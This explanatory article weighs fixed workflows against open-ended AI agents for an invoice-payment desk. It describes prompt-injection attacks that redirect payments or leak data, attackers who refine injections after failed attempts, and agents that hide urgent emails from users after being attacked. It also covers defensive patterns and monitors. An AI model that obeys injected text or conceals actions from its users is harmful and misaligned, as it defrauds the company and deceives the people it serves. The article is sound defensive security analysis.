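# Fixed workflows versus open-ended AI agents for repeated high-risk tasks

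## What fixed workflows and open-ended agents are

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read a mailbox, query a database, send a message or move money. Organisations increasingly give agents daily jobs in which mistakes do damage, such as paying suppliers, triaging bug reports or changing customer records. A system for such a job can take one of two broad forms. An open-ended agent chooses each action based on everything it has read so far. A fixed workflow follows steps and branches that people write and review before use, and it runs the same way each time. Sometimes a language model does a narrow task within one of the steps.

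*Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, draws nearly the same line. It uses "workflow" for models and tools that run along predefined code paths, and "agent" for a model that directs its own process. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. That advice covers the easy cases. The dispute is over jobs in between, where somebody could write down a procedure but it would miss some cases.

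### An invoice desk, built two ways

Suppose a company receives 200 supplier invoices by email each working day. Before paying each one, it has to confirm that it ordered the goods (a purchase order records this), that the amount is right, and that the money is going to the supplier.

In the open-ended version, the company gives an agent an instruction such as "process today's invoices". The agent can read mail and files, send email, change the bank details the company holds for a supplier, and make payments. The model decides which of these to do and when. If a supplier writes that it has changed banks, the agent can look through old correspondence, reply with a question, update the record and pay, even though nobody planned for that case.

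In the fixed version, a program takes the emails one at a time. A model extracts set fields from each: supplier, purchase order number and amount. Ordinary code looks up the purchase order, compares the fields and, if they match, pays the account already on file. Anything else is an exception, a case the workflow does not cover, and goes to a person. No step changes bank details, so the email from the supplier with the new bank also goes to a person.

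The job is repetitive because the company processes 50,000 invoices over 250 working days a year, and they differ mostly in their details. It is high-risk because a run can end in a payment made on the company's authority. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, sorts deployments into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. It puts financial account management in the second-highest tier, for harm that is significant but recoverable, below healthcare and critical infrastructure. However, money transferred to a thief's account may not be recoverable.

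### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how an open-ended agent works, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which Bolin notes could take hundreds of tool calls.

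Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one plus the latest result, until the text grows too long and the harness replaces it with a condensed version. On the invoice desk, the model might first request a list of unread mail, which adds 200 subject lines to the prompt, and then request the first message, which is added too. If one run handles the whole day's batch, then by the fortieth invoice the model is choosing whom to pay based on text that includes thirty-nine earlier emails from people outside the company. No code forces the purchase-order check to happen before the payment, so it happens only if the model, given all that text, requests it.

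### Why an email can act as an instruction

Untrusted content is any text that an attacker could have written or altered. For the invoice desk, that means every incoming email and attachment. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads so that the model acts against the wishes of its user or operator. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a user tells an agent to find the month's invoices among some files and email them to the accounting department. One of the files contains instructions to read other files and email their contents to an attacker.

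*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the basic reason a model would follow instructions planted in the text it reads. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a command in a database field meant for data, such as a name on a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by passing their own command and the data separately, so the database engine can never run the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process marks some passages as instructions and others as data.

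Developers try to add a separation afterwards by labelling each stretch of the prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and training models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how these labels affect the model internally. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Then they ran the classifiers on a real conversation in which every line carried the user label. Despite that label, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning were classified as reasoning with 85% probability on average, and hardly at all as user text. The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded in the group with the least measured confusion about the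 source, compared with 70% in the group with the most.

Not every instruction in an email will work. In a separate test by the same researchers, most models ignored a plain malicious command hidden in a web page. Ye and colleagues argue that such resistance comes largely from models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which offers little protection against unfamiliar ones. David C concludes that designers should assume the model will be confused and estimate the damage as if the attacker had direct access to its tools. For the open-ended invoice agent, those tools would include the company's mailbox, supplier records and payment system.

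### Control flow and data flow

An attacker can target a system's control flow or its data flow. Control flow is which actions the system takes and in what order. Data flow is which values pass from one step to another, such as an account number copied from an email into a payment.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), which describes a system that plans each request in advance, illustrates the difference with an invoice. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward confidential files and the agent obeys, the attacker has changed the control flow. If the invoice contains no instruction but lists the attacker's bank account in place of the supplier's, the agent reads the invoice, checks the amount and pays the attacker, even though it has taken every step the user wanted in the right order. Fixing the steps doesn't prevent the second attack unless one of them takes the account number from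 a safer source.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) covers both cases in a formal definition for agents that commit to a plan before reading untrusted content. An injection succeeds when it adds a call that the plan does not contain or corrupts a value that the plan uses. The definition leaves out agents whose model chooses every call, since they have no prior plan to compare their behaviour with. The lack of a plan also makes incidents harder to investigate. If the open-ended invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details, the log shows only a permitted action, and somebody has to work out from the emails whether the change was legitimate or fraudulent.

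Data is also easier to trace through ordinary software than through a language model. The program text determines where each value goes in ordinary software, whereas *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that every part of a language model's input can influence its output to some extent. In the fixed invoice workflow, a reviewer can see from the code that the account number comes from the company's own records and never passes through a model. The amount does pass through one, so the code then compares it with the purchase order.

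The two terms do not fully capture a subtler route, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls judgment manipulation. The data sways the model's decision even though the model never treats it as a command. Suppose the workflow asks a model whether the goods on an invoice match the description on the purchase order, yes or no. A fraudulent supplier could add reassuring language to the invoice that has nothing to do with the goods. If the model then wrongly answers "yes", the answer is still in the right format, so the program moves to the next permitted step.

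### How much latitude the model has

Latitude is the range of actions, and orders of actions, that the model may choose. Fixed workflows give the model little latitude, open-ended agents give it much more, and some designs fall in between.

| Design | Who sets the steps, and when | What the model decides | On the invoice desk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain code | Programmers, before use | Nothing | Suppliers submit a structured form; code matches it and pays |
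| Code with bounded model calls | Programmers, before use | The content of set outputs | A model extracts fields from the email; code does the rest |
| Per-run plan | A model, for each request, before it reads untrusted content | The steps, once | A model writes today's procedure, then software executes it |
| Open-ended agent | A model, during the run | Every next step | A model reads, asks, updates and pays as it sees fit |

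A bounded model call has a set input and a set output format, and it cannot choose the next step. Its answer can still matter a great deal. For example, the extracted purchase order number determines which branch the code takes, but programmers wrote the branches. The six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues catalogue mostly fall in the two middle rows.

*Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, sets out another scale. Level 0 is a single request to a single model. At Level 1, a system makes several model calls in a predetermined order that no input or output can change. At Level 2, a model's output can send the work down different branches, but only at predetermined points and without loops. At Level 3, the model decides freely whether, when and how to call tools, and can revise its own plan. The fixed invoice workflow is at Level 2 if each invoice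 counts as one run, and the open-ended agent is at Level 3.

Those two levels differ in whether anyone can list the possible paths. The fixed workflow has about four: the extraction fails, the purchase order does not exist, the amount is wrong, or everything matches and the program pays. A reviewer can go through them in an afternoon. The open-ended agent has five kinds of action (read mail, read files, send email, change bank details, pay), so a ten-step run can go 5¹⁰ ways, or nearly ten million, before counting the different recipients and amounts. More generally, NVIDIA says that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that tracing where untrusted data might end up becomes close to intractable.

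The same framework separates autonomy from risk and attributes most of the risk to an agent's tools. A Level 3 agent that can only read public web pages may be fairly harmless. The two invoice systems differ in tools as well as autonomy, since the fixed one cannot change bank details. The company could remove that tool from the open-ended agent too, which would make it somewhat safer without prescribing a procedure. When a restricted system does better in a test, the cause may therefore be its fixed procedure, its limited tools, or both.

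Giving an agent a written procedure does not by itself limit its choice of actions. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) places "skills" at the flexible end of its own range. A skill is a set of natural-language instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, and the model still chooses each action as it follows them. If a company wrote its invoice procedure as a skill and auditors approved every line, the agent using it would still be open-ended.

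### A plan for one run and a workflow for many

The per-run plan is the design most easily confused with a fixed workflow. It is a list of steps or a program that a model writes for one request before it reads untrusted content, and must then follow. In Girrens and Wang's system, a planning model runs once per request and writes every step. Software checks the plan and then executes it, and cannot add, drop or reorder steps. The planner never sees what the tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a plan to read three emails and send their contents to the user. The emails affect what the message says, but not whether it is sent.

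This design resembles a fixed workflow in that both protect the order of steps from anything in the emails. But in a fixed workflow, people review one procedure and the company runs it 50,000 times a year, whereas a model that plans each invoice separately writes 50,000 procedures that normally nobody reads. The planner never sees the emails, so an attacker can't use one to make it leave out the purchase-order check, but it can still leave out the check by mistake.

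Geambasu and colleagues work through an example: "Book the Airbnb hotel that Bob recommended in his recent email." A model might write a script on the spot that searches the inbox for messages from Bob that mention Airbnb, has a model extract the listing and dates, and books. The script cannot delete files or forward the inbox, but it relies on an untested extraction prompt and assumes that the message it finds is from the right Bob. Engineers with more time to think might build a different system, which the paper sketches. A model flags emails that look like accommodation recommendations, code checks that the link goes to a trusted booking site, and a button appears that the user can choose to click. If an attacker misleads this model, a button appears in the wrong place. Geambasu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the right design and that their overall proposal rests on hypotheses.

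The per-run plan can serve a request nobody anticipated. Unlike an open-ended agent, however, it does not allow replanning, which means changing the planned steps in response to what turns up during the run. If Bob's email says that the details are in a shared document, a script with no step for opening documents cannot continue.

Much of the experimental evidence on restricting agents concerns plans written for a single run, because the usual tests consist of one-off requests. A low rate of successful attacks in these tests is evidence for committing to steps before reading the data, but the tests do not measure the benefits of reviewing or reusing a plan. Their task failure rates also do not carry over directly to reused workflows. A per-run planner fails some tasks because it wrote a bad plan, and a company that runs the same procedure every day would probably have found and fixed that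 fault in the first week.

### Attack success rate and utility

These experiments often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes correctly. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, measures both in simulated offices, chat channels, travel agencies and banks. In one banking task, the agent must pay a bill stored in a text file. The testers pair this task with attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and use code to check the simulated bank's final state to see where the money went. They report utility with and without attacks separately because an injection can spoil the user's task even when the attacker gains nothing.

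Suppose, using invented figures, that testers give each version of the invoice desk 200 ordinary invoices and then 50 that carry an injected instruction to pay an attacker. The open-ended agent handles 184 of the 200 correctly, a utility of 92%, and pays the attacker in 3 of the 50 attempts, an attack success rate of 6%. The fixed workflow pays 160 correctly and passes the other 40 to a person, so its utility is 80%. It never pays the attacker, so its attack success rate is 0%.

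On a strict count, the workflow's 40 exceptions are failures, just as 40 wrong payments would be, though a finance department would see a large difference between the two. The 6% is a rate per attempt, so an attacker who can send one invoice a day, each with an independent 6% chance of success, has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty days (1 − 0.94³⁰). Zero successes in 50 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, because a system with a true rate of nearly 6% would get the same result about one time in twenty.

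The result also depends on which attacks the testers tried. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and they made their benchmark extensible so that others could add adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to a particular defence or model. A 0% attack success rate against a stock list of injections is weaker evidence of security than the same rate against someone who has studied the workflow for a month, though both look the same in a results table.

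## The argument for fixing the procedure of a repeated task

A company that runs its invoice desk as a fixed workflow gives up the agent's ability to deal with surprises. The argument that this is a good trade has five premises:

1. A plan that a model improvises in seconds has skipped the design, testing and staged release that make ordinary software dependable.
2. A program should have only the powers its job requires, and sensitive data should change only through approved procedures.
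3. A task that repeats gives attackers more attempts.
4. Repetition spreads the cost of reviewing a procedure over many runs.
5. Reviewers can compare each run with a known procedure.

Each of these arguments is at least partly right, but they don't all support the same conclusion. Spreading the work of review over many runs is a reason to write the steps down once and reuse them. Limiting a program's powers is, by itself, only a reason to give the agent fewer tools.

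### Plans made in seconds

Geambasu and colleagues argue that improvised plans are under-engineered. Software that sends email, moves money and books travel for someone would normally go through weeks of design, security evaluation, internal trials and gradual release. An agent assembles the equivalent in seconds or minutes, often for pennies. In the past, they say, developers would have called the result a makeshift prototype and kept it away from customers.

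A request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended can be used to compare three designs. In the simplest, an open-ended agent searches the inbox, finds the listing and dates, and calls a booking tool. This can fail even without an attacker, because there may be two Bobs, or one thread may mention several sets of dates. An attacker can redirect the agent through any message that turns up in the search. Because the agent also has tools for unrelated jobs, the attacker could make it delete files or transfer money.

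In the next design, a model writes restrictions for each request before the work starts. These can be a policy on which actions to allow, as in the system Conseca, or a plan for that run, as in the system CaMeL. The model has to predict what the task will need, so the restrictions may block necessary actions or allow harmful ones. The script in the previous section, which never checks which Bob wrote the message, is an example of this design.

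Geambasu and colleagues also object in general to having a model write policies on the spot. Keeping untrusted content away from that model protects against attackers, but the model can still write an unsafe policy on its own. The user can also unknowingly ask for something unsafe, such as skipping an authentication check.

The third design, the engineered one, has a booking button that the user can choose to click. It handles each email as it arrives and never searches the inbox, so it never has to guess which message the user meant.

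This design looks safer than the other two, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from fixing the steps. The design also adds a human decision and a list of trusted sites, and it removes most of the tools. A developer could make all of those changes to an open-ended agent.

The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments on any of the three designs. It proposes a shared "AI Workflow Store" from which agents would fetch vetted workflows. The proposal depends on two hypotheses that Geambasu and colleagues have not tested. The first is that AI-driven software engineering, given enough time and computing power, can produce workflows that are more reliable and secure than improvised plans. The second is that enough users will make similar requests to cover the cost of that engineering. The proposal is also meant for personal assistants, and Geambasu and colleagues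 say that enterprise and coding agents typically go through this kind of engineering already, mostly done by people. The second hypothesis is much easier to believe for an invoice desk, since one company's 50,000 invoices a year provide the repetition. A company could also avoid relying on the first by paying human engineers.

A defender of open-ended agents could reply that developers now test the model instead of the plan. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models, so that it could fix them before wider deployment. A model that improvises an invoice procedure may therefore have had a good deal of adversarial testing. But nobody has tested it against the supplier records of the business using it, or against that business's rules on how far an invoice may differ from the purchase order. Geambasu and colleagues expect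 that fixing faults in one specific use will improve that use more directly than general training can.

### Least privilege and approved procedures

The second premise combines two old rules of computer security. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, an error does less damage, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. The open-ended invoice agent breaks the rule because it can change bank details during every run, although very few invoices require this.

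Least privilege covers which actions a program may take, and leaves their order open, so the company could comply just by taking that power away. Another of the eight principles gives fixed workflows more support. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple, because a path that gives unwanted access will not show up in normal use, and people can find it only by close inspection. The fixed invoice workflow has about four paths for a reviewer to inspect, while the open-ended agent has millions. (They also say that their principles work best as warnings and are not absolute rules.)

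Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, came closer to requiring a procedure. They observed that most discussion of computer security was about keeping information secret, while businesses worried more about whether their records were correct. Wilson worked at Ernst & Whinney, an accounting firm, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The policy he and Clark proposed draws on commercial practice. Under this policy, people can change sensitive records only through certified procedures, and the system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data.

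Clark and Wilson also wanted different people to handle different parts of a transaction. In their purchasing example, these parts are authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and approving the payment. One person who could do all four could order from a fictitious company and pay it. An open-ended invoice agent that can change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account has a similar combination of powers.

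However, Clark and Wilson's rule applies to each transaction, and an invoice desk does many things besides transactions. The company could give an open-ended agent a payment tool that looks up the purchase order, compares the amount, pays only the account on file and refuses everything else. The agent could still read and ask questions in any order, but it could not pay without the check, because the same code does both. This tool is a small fixed workflow, so much of the disagreement about the invoice desk is about how much of the job to put inside such workflows. A safe payment tool would not stop the agent from emailing confidential files to a stranger, so the company would still have to limit the risks from the agent's other tools.

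Another rule in Clark and Wilson's policy is difficult for fixed workflows to meet too. A certified procedure that takes input from outside must turn it into valid data or reject it, for every possible input. A programmer can show that code handling a date field does this, but nobody can show it for a language model reading an email. The invoice workflow comes close to meeting the rule only where ordinary code checks the model's output, as when it compares the amount with the purchase order. It would fall short if it acted on a model's output about whether the goods match their description.

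### More runs, more attempts

Write p for the chance that one attack attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the chances of the next, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With p = 0.1% and the same n, it is about 9.5%. For small p, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after roughly 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 attempts at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. So if a model becomes ten times harder to fool, the attacker needs about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success.

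An attack success rate of 1% is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate from Anthropic's tests against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and calls it "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

The n in the formula is the number of attacks, so it is zero for a company that has processed 50,000 invoices, all of them honest. An attacker who sets out to send 700 bogus invoices may be blocked long before the last one. Repeating the task helps the attacker by keeping the target open and predictable. The desk receives mail from strangers every working day, and an attacker whose email fails on Monday can reword it and try again on Tuesday.

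The security company Gray Swan tests models with repeated injection attempts, and its results can be used to check the independence assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one Anthropic model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives them for two later ones. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

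| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time. A likely reason is that p is an average over test scenarios, some of which are much easier to attack than others. If 2% of attempts succeeded against half of all invoice desks and none succeeded against the other half, the average rate would be 1%, and the formula would predict that 63% of desks fall within 100 attempts. The actual figure would be 43%, because 87% of the weak desks would fall and none of the strong ones would. A company that doesn't know which kind of desk it has could still face the 87% risk.

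The attack success rate also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A company therefore can't assume that a value of p taken from a model's published score applies to its own mailbox.

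Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. *IterInject* (2026) tested an automated attack that revises its injected text using feedback from earlier failures. Across four models and 992 test cases, the unrevised text worked 19 times, or about 2%. With revision, the total rose to 635, or 64%. Independent attempts at 2% would need more than 50 tries to reach that level, whereas the successful attacks took about three tries on average. The models were GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack succeeded in 86 of 248 cases against GLM-5.1 and in 237 of 248 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An attacker outside a company would usually get less feedback, but at an invoice desk, a payment or an email from accounts asking for a missing purchase order number is very clear feedback.

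Attackers can also learn from one another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The researchers found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, but it pools hundreds of people who could switch to a new scenario or model whenever they liked, so it is weak evidence about whether one person working on one target would improve. The participants could also see the conversation leading up to their injection, which a fraudster writing to an accounts department could not.

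The obvious objection is that models keep getting harder to fool. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a newer public tracker from Gray Swan, in which attackers compromised Google's two best models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against the weakest model, an open one from Nvidia. If p falls far enough, the total risk stays negligible over any realistic number of emails.

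For now, the reply works only for companies that use the best models, and it depends on the attacks in the test resembling those in the mailbox. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is still about 18%. OpenAI has said that the industry may never fully solve prompt injection, according to the same article in The Decoder.

A fixed workflow limits the damage an attacker can do by fooling the model, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool. An attacker can make as many attempts on the invoice workflow's extraction step as on the open-ended agent. Fooling the agent can produce a payment to a new account, while fooling the extraction step produces a wrong supplier name or amount, which the code then compares with the purchase order. The calculation therefore supports any design that limits what one successful attack can achieve,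 not only fixed workflows.

### One review for 50,000 runs

When a task is repeated often, designing and reviewing one fixed workflow takes far less staff time than checking a new plan for every case. If engineers spend 100 hours designing, attacking and reviewing the invoice workflow, that works out to about seven seconds per invoice over 50,000 invoices. If a model wrote a new plan for every invoice and a person spent five minutes checking each plan, the checking would take more than 4,000 hours a year, so in practice nobody would do it.

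Handling exceptions will probably cost the company more than review, however. In the invented test from the previous section, the workflow passed 40 of 200 invoices to a person. At that rate, staff would handle 10,000 exceptions a year, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. The company can add branches so that the workflow handles more cases, but then there is more to review. Geambasu and colleagues also describe how a workflow becomes harder to vet thoroughly as it covers more requests. They expect continuing costs as well, because the outside services that a workflow calls will change.

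Reuse also spreads mistakes. Suppose the code accepts any invoice within 5% of the purchase order, to allow for shipping. A supplier who notices can add 4.9% to every bill. On 500 invoices a year of $2,000 each, that comes to $49,000, and the workflow will approve them all because it applies the same rule each time. An open-ended agent might also approve many of them, but less predictably, and it might flag the pattern. If many companies used the same workflow from a shared store, suppliers could exploit the 5% rule at all of them. However, a company can repair a fixed rule once and the repair applies to every later run, whereas an agent that made a bad decision on one invoice may or may not make it again.

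How exceptions are handled also affects security. Geambasu and colleagues consider a version of their store in which the agent improvises when no workflow matches a request, and they acknowledge that such requests get no more protection than an ordinary open-ended agent provides. In their design, the match can depend on the user's request, which an attacker doesn't control. At an invoice desk, whether a case is an exception depends on the incoming email. If the company sent exceptions to an open-ended agent to save those 1,700 hours, a fraudster could reach that agent just by leaving out the purchase order number.

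### Comparing a run with the procedure

Dziemian and colleagues give a good reason to want a known procedure against which to check an agent's actions. In most of their scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the attacker's instructions. The agent marks a message about a critical contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and presents a list that looks normal. The log would show what happened, but the researchers say such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

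When the workflow for processing invoices is fixed, every run should match one of about four known sequences. A short program can then check all 50,000 runs and flag any payment that has no purchase-order lookup before it.

Being able to spot a missing step in the log is less of an advantage than it first seems, because the code in a fixed workflow always does the lookup before paying. A missing lookup would point to a bug or to someone tampering with the workflow itself. The remaining attacks are false values and misleading text that sways a model's judgement. Both leave every step in the right place in the log, so reviewers have to check the values to catch them. The fixed workflow helps with this because it records the same fields for every invoice. An auditor can sort a year of invoices by supplier and look for bills that are always 4.9% too high.

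Checking the order of steps would catch more if the company applied it to an open-ended agent. Software could monitor the agent's tool calls and block any payment that did not follow a successful lookup, while leaving the agent free to do everything else. Geambasu and colleagues count policies that require certain calls to happen in a certain order as one possible way to represent a workflow.

### Anthropic's four questions

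Some security teams decide case by case how much freedom an agent should have. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes how Anthropic, where he is deputy chief information security officer, reviews proposals for internal agents. The reviewers ask four questions:

- What untrusted content does the agent read?
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- How much damage could it do if it went wrong?
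- Can the company see what the agent is doing and tell it apart from what users do?

The company uses the answers to guide how it applies a principle Clinton calls least agency, which means granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. None of the questions is about whether the steps are fixed. If the agent reads nothing an outsider could have written, Clinton considers the risk specific to agents near zero and recommends moving quickly.

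His main example is an agent that helps with production failures. It could read internal logs, post in the company's Slack and draft documents, but it had no tool for changing code. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before any human arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A human still had to review the fix, as with all such changes.

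Clinton takes this as evidence that limits on access work even when a model does something new. That seems partly fair, since the one step that could have done harm still required a person. But the reviewers had listed the agent's possible actions as reading logs and writing messages and documents, when in fact a message could trigger a code change. An agent that is allowed to talk to other agents can do more than its list of permissions suggests. A fixed workflow would have prevented the surprise, but the company would not have gotten the fix. This is also a single case, reported by the company itself, and it involved no attacker.

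The answers to the four questions are much worse for the invoice desk. The desk reads email from strangers all day and can make payments on the company's authority. Clinton recommends human review of any destructive or irreversible decision when an agent draws on untrusted sources, and payments to thieves are often irreversible. Approving all 200 daily payments, at two minutes each, would fill most of a person's working day. The company could save much of that time by having code check each payment against its purchase order and send only the mismatches to a person, as the fixed workflow already does.

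## What each restricted design guarantees against injected instructions

When code checks each payment against a purchase order, a fraudster who fools the model still can't make the company pay for something it never ordered. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalize this idea, arguing that once a model has read untrusted content, the system around it must make it impossible for that content to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The model's output also shouldn't cause harm later, for example through a link that leaks data when someone clicks it, or through text that misleads the next model that reads it.

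An invoice desk can't fully follow this principle, because an invoice is untrusted content meant to trigger a payment. The company can at most restrict an email to triggering a payment the company already owes, to an account already on file.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower designs that can. They describe six patterns, each of which limits what injected text can do but also rules out some tasks.

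### Action selector

In the action-selector pattern, a model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and receives none of their results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that can retrieve a link to a customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password or payment details. Since the model never reads files, web pages or query results, instructions hidden in them can't affect it.

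The model still reads the request, so on the invoice desk it matters who writes it. If a clerk types "pay what's due this week" and the model picks "run the approved payment batch", the model reads no supplier's text. If the company instead feeds each email to the model, which picks from "match against purchase order", "send to the disputes team" and "ask a person", a fraudster who fools the model can get any of the three. Every action on the list therefore has to be safe for a stranger to choose.

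The model also can't process the content, so an invoice desk couldn't use this pattern to read the amount off an invoice. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to an assistant that sorts a user's files, most of the effort shifts to writing the predefined commands, and the assistant mostly loses the ability to judge what a file is about.

### Plan-then-execute

In its simplest form, the per-run plan is a list of tool calls. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan has two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails John Doe. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can replace the body of the email with anything.

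The protection depends on how much of each call the plan fixes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if the file-sorting assistant commits only to a command for finding files and another for moving them, an injection could still make the model find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, if an invoice plan leaves the model to copy the account number from the email, an attacker can supply their own number and get paid without adding a step.

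Something also has to stop the model from departing from the plan. Dongol gives the example of an agent that looks up a user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. The plan doesn't include fetching a web page, but the agent has a tool for doing so, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the web address. If the model makes that call and nothing blocks it, the attacker gets the number.

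Dongol proposes combining a monitor, a program that allows or denies every tool call, with a "fence". When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. A delay of even one step is too long, because the injected call can go out in between. However, a full fence would stop the invoice desk from working, since it has to pay invoices after reading them. The desk needs a monitor that allows the planned payment and checks its details.

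Since the pattern rules out replanning, a database assistant can't use the results of its first query to decide whether it needs another. An invoice desk couldn't write back to a supplier with a question that came up only when it read the invoice.

### Map-reduce

Map-reduce is named after a distributed computing method that processes pieces of a job separately ("map") and then combines the results ("reduce"). Here, a separate model call with no harmful tools reads each document. The second stage can be ordinary code, or another model with tools if software first checks that the first stage's outputs can't contain instructions, for example by accepting only numbers.

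Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this pattern to an agent that searches files for the month's invoices and emails them to accounting. A separate model call checks each file for an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same with a real invoice, and the file has no effect on the results for other files. A second model then writes and sends the email. This step is safe only if that model attaches the chosen files without reading them, because reading them would expose it to the injected instructions.

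The fixed invoice workflow is a map-reduce design with code as its second stage. Each email has its own extraction call, so the model reads each invoice without seeing the others. A fraudster can still put false values into their own record. The isolation also removes useful context. If a supplier writes "this replaces the invoice I sent on Monday", the model cannot see Monday's invoice, so the workflow has to pass the case to a person.

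### Dual model

In April 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, as he recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content. That task is left to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as $ADDRESS, and the privileged model works only with those names. For example, it can issue a command to email $ADDRESS, and the software fills in the real address when it sends the message.

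An injection therefore can't give the privileged model an instruction, but it can make the quarantined model return a false answer. If a clerk asks the system to pay a supplier's latest invoice and the privileged model requests a payment of $AMOUNT to $ACCOUNT, the attacker may have chosen both values.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe another risk, in an assistant that drafts email replies. The quarantined model may need sensitive information to write the draft, and an injection could make it hide that information in the reply using invisible characters. If an invoice desk answers suppliers' questions this way, the model call that reads one supplier's email should not have access to another supplier's prices.

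The privileged model can't complete a request such as "do what the supplier asks in this email", because it would have to read the email to know which tools to use. Developers can relax this limit a little by letting the model see answers in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

### Code-then-execute

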